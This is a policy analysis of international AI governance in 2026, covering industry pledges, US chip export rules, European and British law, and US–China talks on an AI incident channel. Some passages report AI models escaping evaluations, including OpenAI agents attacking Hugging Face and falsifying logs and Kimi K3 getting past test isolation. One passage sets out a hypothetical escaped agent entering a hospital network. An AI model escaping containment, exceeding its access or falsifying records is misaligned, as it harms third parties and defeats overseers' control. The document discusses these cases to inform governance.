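Some of the pressure for stricter rules comes from inside the companies. In July 2026, employees published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation.

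Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The companies cannot take the third step, because only governments can conclude a treaty. Amodei's essay matters for international policy mainly because it weakens one argument against an agreement, that American companies would all resist limits on their work. Executives may still be more willing to praise a slowdown than to accept a specific limit that costs them money.

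On 9 September, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules. These would not apply to developers in China, but they would make it easier for the United States to join a treaty, because the government would already have the legal power to make companies comply and so could keep its promises to other countries. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want such rules too, since they would bind competitors that spend less on safety.

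A few members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the sponsors as leading progressives, so they would need many allies outside the progressive wing to pass the bill.

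The pause would last until regulators had set safety requirements, while the ban would be permanent. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*, the ban would cover AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, as well as any AI that could endanger humanity. Companies that violated the law could be broken up, and their executives could go to prison for decades. Regulators would find it difficult to decide when a model outperformed people at most mental tasks, because models improve unevenly. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when the new Congress meets.

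Sanders's bill would ban "superintelligence", meaning systems beyond human ability, whereas Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI that is already on sale. A joint US–Chinese text that left the term undefined could therefore cover almost any AI system or only ones that do not exist yet.

The usual objection to the bill is that an American law cannot stop Chinese developers. Bessent said in June that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He later warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (The Business Times, *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*). Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown, arguing that this would help China catch up (Associated Press, in Boston 25 News, 2026, *Bessent*).

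This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that would slow both countries. If China had to stop at the same point, it could not use the pause to overtake the United States. American officials would still have to be confident of detecting a secret Chinese project, and they might prefer to keep racing because they expect to win. The Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Trump told leaders in Manila the United States was ahead "by quite a bit". A government that believes this has less to gain from a shared limit than one that fears it is falling behind.

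### The White House Accord

Trump's main answer to the calls for regulation was a voluntary agreement with the industry. On 29 September, the day he said he did not want to govern AI with Xi, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls over their AI, use an external auditor and have a board committee oversee safety. Trump promised to appoint someone to supervise the arrangement, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

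Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor would risk bad publicity and the president's anger. The president's anger may be a serious risk for companies that want government contracts, though that depends on who is president and on his relations with the company.

The accord is also not an international commitment. The American government made it with its own companies, so China could not complain of a breach if Meta ignored its promises. A government can bind itself by a public promise, as in the French nuclear case, but Trump did not promise other countries anything on behalf of the United States.

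It could still be useful in later negotiations. If outside auditors worked well in the six companies, Congress could make audits compulsory, and the United States could then offer to require them in return for similar Chinese rules. For now, American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts only that the companies have said they will accept outside audits.

### Chip controls and the rule of November 2026

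The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Companies need many thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The most advanced chip China can now buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips.

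In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to chips sent to other countries for entities headquartered in China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary in the National Law Review, explains that this rule did not expressly cover rented computing power. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips therefore seemed free to rent time on them in a foreign data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips.

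A new rule is meant to close this gap. BIS filed it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, the day of Trump's APEC speech, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

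BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. Around 750 H100s reach the limit, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power for a small project without a licence, but not enough to train a frontier model.

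The rule has several other parts, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes:

- Data centres that already rent more than the limit to these companies have 90 days to get a licence.
- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.
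- BIS repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS had never enforced it.

The new rule also reverses earlier official advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS now says that renting such capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Companies that relied on the old advice may well challenge this in court.

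The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the officials who wanted it were mainly in other parts of the government. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bessent had pushed for it for months, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a milder approach. Bessent prevailed only hours before he left for China to discuss AI safety.

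American officials say that the chip controls are not open to negotiation in those talks. They see the controls as a way to protect American security and keep the lead. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also said in September that the controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent treats safety talks as a priority but will not give up chip limits for them. There is also a tactical reason to keep the two subjects separate. If Washington offered chips in return for safety measures, Beijing could seek a better deal by withholding measures it would have taken anyway.

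Chinese officials are unlikely to accept this separation. They see the controls as an attempt to contain China, and Remler expects them to raise the subject because chips are the main obstacle to Chinese progress in AI. Trump has been less firm than his officials. When asked before the summit about the dispute in his team, he said one view was not to insult China and the other was to "do what you have to do", and that neither was wrong or right. He can also loosen the controls without a vote in Congress, so China has some reason to keep asking him to do so.

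The two governments can keep chips out of talks about an incident channel because the channel works the same way however many chips each side has. Keeping chips out of negotiations over a limit on training frontier models would be much harder. Such a limit would probably restrict the computing power developers may use, and China would want to know whether it could obtain enough chips to reach the limit.

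## The European Union, the United Kingdom and other powers

The United States has signed only one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the treaty, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, but not China or India.

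### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The convention will bind its parties once in force, but the duties it places on them are broad. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party must take measures to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must identify and reduce risks, and require testing before first use "where appropriate". They must also give people whose rights an AI system violates a way to complain, set up independent oversight and, within two years of joining, report on what they have done. A Conference of the Parties could recommend how to interpret the convention but could not impose penalties.

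These rules apply in full to public bodies and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government must declare whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe (2024) accepts in its explanatory report that these other measures may be voluntary. The EU and Norway have said they will apply the convention's rules to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. An American government that wanted to ratify could try to rely on something like the White House Accord.

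The convention has three large exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all, which is outside the Council of Europe's work in general. Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

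### Why the convention is not yet in force

The Council of Europe's AI convention will enter into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), with entries from 2 to 9 November, lists no further ratification.

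The EU counts towards the five but is not a Council member, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from members. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, probably because the European Commission holds that only the EU has the power to join, as set out in its proposal on the convention (reproduced by EU Monitor). The required member ratifications will therefore most likely come from the 15 other Council members that have signed, such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. A waiting period of at least three months would follow. If four of these countries ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

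The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Governments improve their reputation as soon as they sign. Ratifying takes parliamentary work and would help start a conference that could develop shared expectations of how governments should behave. The EU had less to lose than most, because it had already passed its own AI law and plans to carry out the convention through that law.

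China cannot join the convention until it enters into force. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers may then invite other countries to accede, but only if every party agrees. Under Council of Europe guidance (2025), a country normally applies by letter, an invitation lapses after five years, and non-members that join must help pay for monitoring.

China is unlikely to apply to join the convention. Parties must try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. China's leaders reject these principles as Western ideas. China could not opt out of this obligation, because the convention allows only one reservation, which is for federal states.

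### Whether it reaches the most serious dangers

| Danger | What the convention would do |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Require governments to manage the risks of released systems, but exempt most work before release |
| Misuse | Require governments to address threats to human rights from companies' systems, if only by voluntary measures |
| Autonomous weapons | Nothing, because defence is excluded |
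| AI in nuclear command | Nothing, for the same reason |

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped during an internal evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the convention covers such an evaluation because an escaped system may expose private data. But that argument depends on a link to human rights, and nothing in the convention would have limited the models' training. The convention requires parties to consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but each party decides for itself, and building a dangerous system is not clearly a "use".

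Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private companies to limit the convention's effect. The declarations by the EU and Norway partly address the exemption for companies, though few frontier developers are based in either. The parties could later add agreements to the convention, including one on frontier AI, but adding one on weapons would be much harder.

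### The European Union's law and its call for an agreement

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with frontier AI more directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any serious risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse among the risks to assess.

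These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand information and access, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American developers therefore have a legal duty in Europe to assess risks that their own government mostly leaves to voluntary promises.

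The EU's reach depends on companies wanting to sell there. A Chinese developer with no European revenue could put a model online for anyone to download, and the Commission would find it hard to collect a fine. The AI Act also exempts most research and testing before release. When Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in 2026 because it feared hackers would use it, the Commission met the company several times but still had no access by May. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who expected the new powers to secure access "if needed".

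EU institutions have also called for an international agreement. In late September 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission would keep seeking an agreement on AI safety despite American opposition, according to the Armenian news site Mitk. In November the European Parliament asked for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. The request was part of a resolution on AI in European democracy, which passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution does not bind the Commission, but the EU needs Parliament's consent to conclude most major treaties.

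On 1 December Hungary's technology minister told his EU colleagues that the EU should take a common position and start work on a global agreement. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in laboratories developing advanced models. But Germany's digital minister said Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers, and Poland's representative asked for more investment and automated defences against cyberattacks, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

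EU leaders want to catch up too. At their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin in November, they heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and from the chief executive of the French developer Mistral. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. The Commission estimates that "tech sovereignty" will take at least €500 billion in investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Governments can support both safety testing and a larger European industry. A cap on training would be harder to reconcile with expanding that industry, because it might leave Europe permanently behind the United States and China.

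The EU could probably join a treaty on commercial AI as a single party, as it did with the convention, but it could not commit its members' armed forces. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes and leaves those fields to national governments, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains. A treaty that also covered military AI would need the consent of each member state it would bind.

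### The United Kingdom

Britain did more than any other country to put frontier AI on the diplomatic agenda when it organised the Bletchley summit in 2023. It has been less active on binding rules. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim that July. By September 2026, it had not introduced a bill. Ministers have argued that existing regulators should deal with most AI where people use it, for instance in medicine or finance.

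Britain's main contribution is its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and publishes some of the results. It also supports the international scientific report on AI safety that began at Bletchley. The institute has found problems in both American and Chinese models. Kimi K3, for example, got around the isolation of one of its tests. Governments that distrust each other could use the institute's findings as common evidence, though Beijing might hesitate to rely on findings from a close American ally.

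The institute has no legal power to inspect a model before release, so it depends on companies' cooperation. A frontier AI bill could make testing compulsory and would give Britain something to offer in negotiations. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, is based in London, so British law could reach important frontier research directly.

Britain signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. Before ratifying, the government must lay the convention before both Houses of Parliament, as Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* notes. It would also have to decide how far the rules apply to private companies, a choice the convention leaves to each state, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

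By December 2025, over 100 UK parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. One of them, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, wanted Britain to champion an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence until people knew how to contain it. Supporters of the campaign do not necessarily support his proposed ban. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 suggests that the government would be reluctant to endorse an international text that Washington opposed.

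### France, India, Russia and the Gulf states

**France's** digital minister said at the December meeting that the country wants Europe to help shape the rules on AI safety. France also has an AI company to protect. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation of general-purpose models instead of binding duties. France alone could not normally block an EU treaty on commercial AI, but it could do so with three other countries if the four together had more than 35% of the EU's population. Its position is stronger on military AI, because it has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and the EU cannot make commitments about France's arsenal.

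**India** says it supports common standards. In Paris in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a collective effort to establish rules that would address risks and build trust. His government has preferred guidelines to a new AI law at home, and its AI diplomacy has centred on developing countries' access to the technology.

India would be hard to persuade to accept the European Parliament's nuclear model. It has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968 because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. An AI treaty that let existing leaders keep their most capable models but stopped others from building them would raise the same objection. India did join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same rules for every party, and destroyed its stockpile. India trains few frontier models today, but it has many skilled engineers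 and a huge market, and other developing countries might follow its example.

**Russia**, like India and China, supports a leading role for the United Nations in AI governance. All three endorsed a July 2025 statement on the subject by the BRICS group of emerging economies, which also stressed national sovereignty. Russian companies are well behind the leading developers, and sanctions make it hard for them to buy advanced chips, so a treaty on training frontier models could probably start without Russia. A treaty on military AI would be much weaker without Russia, because the United States and its European allies would not easily give up a weapon that Russia could still use against them. Russia can also block a text wherever governments decide by consensus.

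**The Gulf states** matter because they have cheap energy, money and room for large data centres. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and American companies announced a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, with OpenAI among the first users. Saudi Arabia is building data centres through a state-backed company, Humain. Both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the UAE also endorsed the BRICS statement. Neither has made a treaty on frontier AI a priority.

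If the Gulf states stayed outside a treaty, developers might move their training there to avoid its limits. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let some Saudi data centres operate under another country's law, so a treaty would need to settle whose inspectors could enter them. But the Gulf states' leverage is limited for now because they rely on American chips. In November 2025 the United States allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If Washington joined a treaty, it could make compliance a condition of further sales.

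### Starting without Washington and Beijing

Finland and Norway led a call in September 2026 for an international body to oversee AI safety. Another 20 countries signed it, and the EU offered its support, Mitk reports. Willing middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but without the leading AI companies, might therefore be able to begin before the United States and China are ready.

The EU and other powers have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory used in AI servers, and Japan supplies essential materials. These countries and the rest of the EU are also customers that American and Chinese developers want to keep.

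Threatening to cut off chip supplies would nevertheless be risky. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a say in where they go. Many of the countries that could make the threat rely on the United States for their defence, and they would also lose sales. A common rule for selling AI in their markets is more realistic, because each government can already set one and companies could comply without their own governments joining an agreement.

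The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* compares the prospects of a UN treaty on AI with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear treaty has been in force since 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A middle-power ban on superintelligence could likewise bind mainly countries that were not building it. A treaty on commercial AI would have one advantage over the nuclear ban, because AI companies earn money by selling abroad, whereas nuclear states do not need to sell their weapons to the treaty's parties.

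Without the United States and China, the middle powers could still agree on the same safety tests, accept each other's results, and require any company selling a frontier model to report serious incidents to all of them. A company would then face one set of demands from a market much larger than the EU's. But the middle powers could not stop a dangerous model that an American or Chinese developer kept for its own use, and a strict limit on their own companies would cost them business without slowing the leaders much.

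A sensible first treaty would therefore put testing and reporting duties into effect at once and delay any limit on training until the United States and China had joined. Making the whole treaty wait for them could stall it. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

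The founders would also have to think about how China would see a text it had not helped write, since Beijing has already complained about small groups and about safety frameworks that leave it out. They could invite Chinese experts to work on the tests from the start, and let any country that accepted the treaty's duties join. Under the Council of Europe's rules, by contrast, a single party could keep China out.

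## The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the meeting at their summit in California six months earlier. The two delegations issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round followed before Biden left office.

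The presidents achieved more than their officials did. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi reached an oral understanding on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both governments published nearly the same sentence about it, so neither could easily deny what it had said.

### The 2026 summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was likely to be the first of four meetings with Xi that year, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists aircraft orders, farm exports and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

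In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute refers to discussion of an AI safety protocol. She thinks Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model gave it momentum. Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for denying China access, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools for themselves while Chinese telecom and logistics networks remained exposed. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credits the summit with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, but the summit produced no public commitment.

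That came in September. On the 20th, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent in New York for trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports in one sentence that they also discussed AI. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The table compares the White House text, as Stan describes it, with the eight points listed in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

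| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which it says both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence", with no mention of a new term |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

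The difference in names is mostly harmless because both terms cover AI in general, and the two texts otherwise match closely. A court would probably not consider them a treaty, since they are separate announcements, unlike the minutes that the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain both signed. They are similar to a political declaration but do not qualify as one.

The two governments had started talks while disagreeing about what the talks should lead to, as officials on both sides soon made clear. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it was ready to continue the dialogue but again stressed the central role of the UN, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026).

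Xinhua also reports that the two countries' armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Its list does not connect the memorandum with AI.

### Whether the November session took place

When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman gave no details and referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

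The Straits Times reports that Bessent also said in his speech of 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would go further than a hotline, since officials would have to discuss how each country decides that a model is safe enough. Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) made a similar suggestion in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin. He proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

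*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, dates the session to 27 November and counts the September talks as the first round. But no public account of a session on that day seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the delegations met or agreed on anything.

The governments may also regard the Shenzhen summit of 19 November as the promised session. Bessent and He Lifeng both attended, and Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Counting the summit as the session would satisfy the September texts, but reports of it mention no exchange of testing methods and no decision on how the channel would work.

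### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes a Chinese account in which the two sides also promised an action plan for their relationship and more cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when the NDTV report appeared.

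Trump said he and Xi both thought it was good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The day after the summit, Bessent described a more specific understanding on military AI, but his wording varied within one interview. The Straits Times reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part each time an autonomous weapon chose a target, while the second would allow a general to order an offensive and leave the targets to machines.

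Neither version specifies what the person must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US government broadcaster VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would count as "involved" but have little control over the decision.

VOA also reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Xi's published remark about human control referred to AI in general. The understanding is therefore much weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which Beijing published itself.

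On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, which was an obvious opportunity to put something about AI in writing. The declaration does not mention AI, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not repeat that humans must control the decision to launch, perhaps because nobody proposed it. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

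Here is where each result belongs on the scale from an oral understanding to a treaty with inspection.

| Result | Public evidence | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Two separate accounts | No commitment |
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | The same promise in both governments' accounts | Oral understanding |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in the American text | No commitment |
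| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Matching promises in two official texts | Almost a political declaration |
| AI under human control, November 2026 | The Chinese account and Trump's remarks | Oral understanding |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's description | Oral understanding, reported by one side |

The commitments have come to cover more kinds of AI without becoming more binding. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, said September's modest results might already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

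### How an incident channel would work

A government can only warn others about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need rules at home that make its big AI developers report serious incidents. Washington and Beijing would then have to settle how grave an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

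Existing reporting rules are an imperfect basis for this. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. They apply mainly to the organisation whose network is attacked, which may not know that an AI system was responsible.

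Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. Without anyone ordering it to, the agent gets out of its test environment and enters a Chengdu hospital's network to use the computers there. The extra load slows down the system doctors use to read scans.

**Discovery.** The company has to notice that the agent has escaped and find out where it went, which can be slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until July 20. VOA reports that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In the Chengdu case, the hospital might well raise the alarm first, and Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers.

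Once the company reports the escape, an American official has to decide whether to tell Beijing. Triolo expects unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to be a likely trigger for a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If unauthorised access is enough, the official calls at once, but if serious harm is required, the official may wait until the scanners fail. By then Beijing may have concluded that it is under attack. But a low threshold could produce so many warnings that neither side took them seriously.

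The responsible office in Beijing has to be able to answer on a Friday night, understand the message and reach the hospital. Triolo suggests using existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The Treasury, which leads the talks for the United States, is not an obvious choice to run a round-the-clock technical service. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that messages about incidents affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

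The hospital needs to know which addresses the agent is using, what it has changed and how to block it. Knowing which software flaw let the agent in would also help, but American officials might hesitate to reveal a flaw that their own hospitals have not yet fixed or that their intelligence services use. The company would want to protect the details of an unreleased model. The governments could agree in advance on the minimum information to share to help stop the damage, and leave the rest for later.

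Chinese officials would still have to decide whether the escape was really an accident, because the United States could send the same message to disguise a deliberate attack. An early warning with details that helped the hospital would be more convincing than an explanation sent after China had traced the intrusion, but it would not prove the escape was accidental.

The September texts settle none of these points. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments have also not said whether the channel covers military systems, or who must give warning when a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese model that anyone can download.

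Even a well-designed channel fails if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries had had a military telephone link since 2008. An AI channel staffed by technicians might be less vulnerable to political disputes, because the technicians would have routine incidents to discuss and could get used to working together.

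### What Chinese and Western scientists asked for

Scientists had proposed much of this before the governments took it up. The most prominent unofficial forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, who also signed the London statement on cyberattacks in April 2026.

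In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI systems. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or unduly increase its own power. It also should not substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers and regulators about whether it could do these things.

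In Venice that September, the scientists proposed that countries set up authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body to coordinate them. Governments would register advanced models and agree on tripwires, or warning signs that would require them to act. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group asked governments to require developers to show that their systems were safe before deployment. It also asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

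Some of what officials did later overlaps with the group's statements. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the Seoul ministers described models that copy themselves or deceive people, and China's safety framework included self-copying that September. The incident channel resembles a small part of the Venice proposal. But many other experts were making similar points, and no government has publicly credited the group with any of these decisions.

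Officials have also left out the most demanding parts. Neither government has adopted the red lines as law. The incident channel has no thresholds at which anyone would have to stop a model, and CICIR's shared risk levels would not by themselves require anyone to do so.

Mythos probably influenced the timing more than any joint statement did. Lee's account suggests that Chinese officials became interested once a particular American model seemed able to threaten Chinese networks. The scientists' work may have mattered by giving officials ready-made proposals when they wanted some. This is hard to test because governments rarely publish what persuaded them.

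### How two-party arrangements become multilateral

The Cold War is the obvious precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Washington needed about half a day to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's letters. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line for typed messages. In August, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other countries signed within months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

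Negotiations on a nuclear test ban began in 1958, five years before Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline, so the hotline was not the first step towards the treaties. The Cuban missile crisis gave the American and Soviet leaders a reason to conclude both the hotline agreement and the test ban. The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998, and it has not led to any limit on their nuclear weapons. An AI incident channel would be useful in itself, but there is little reason to assume that a treaty would follow.

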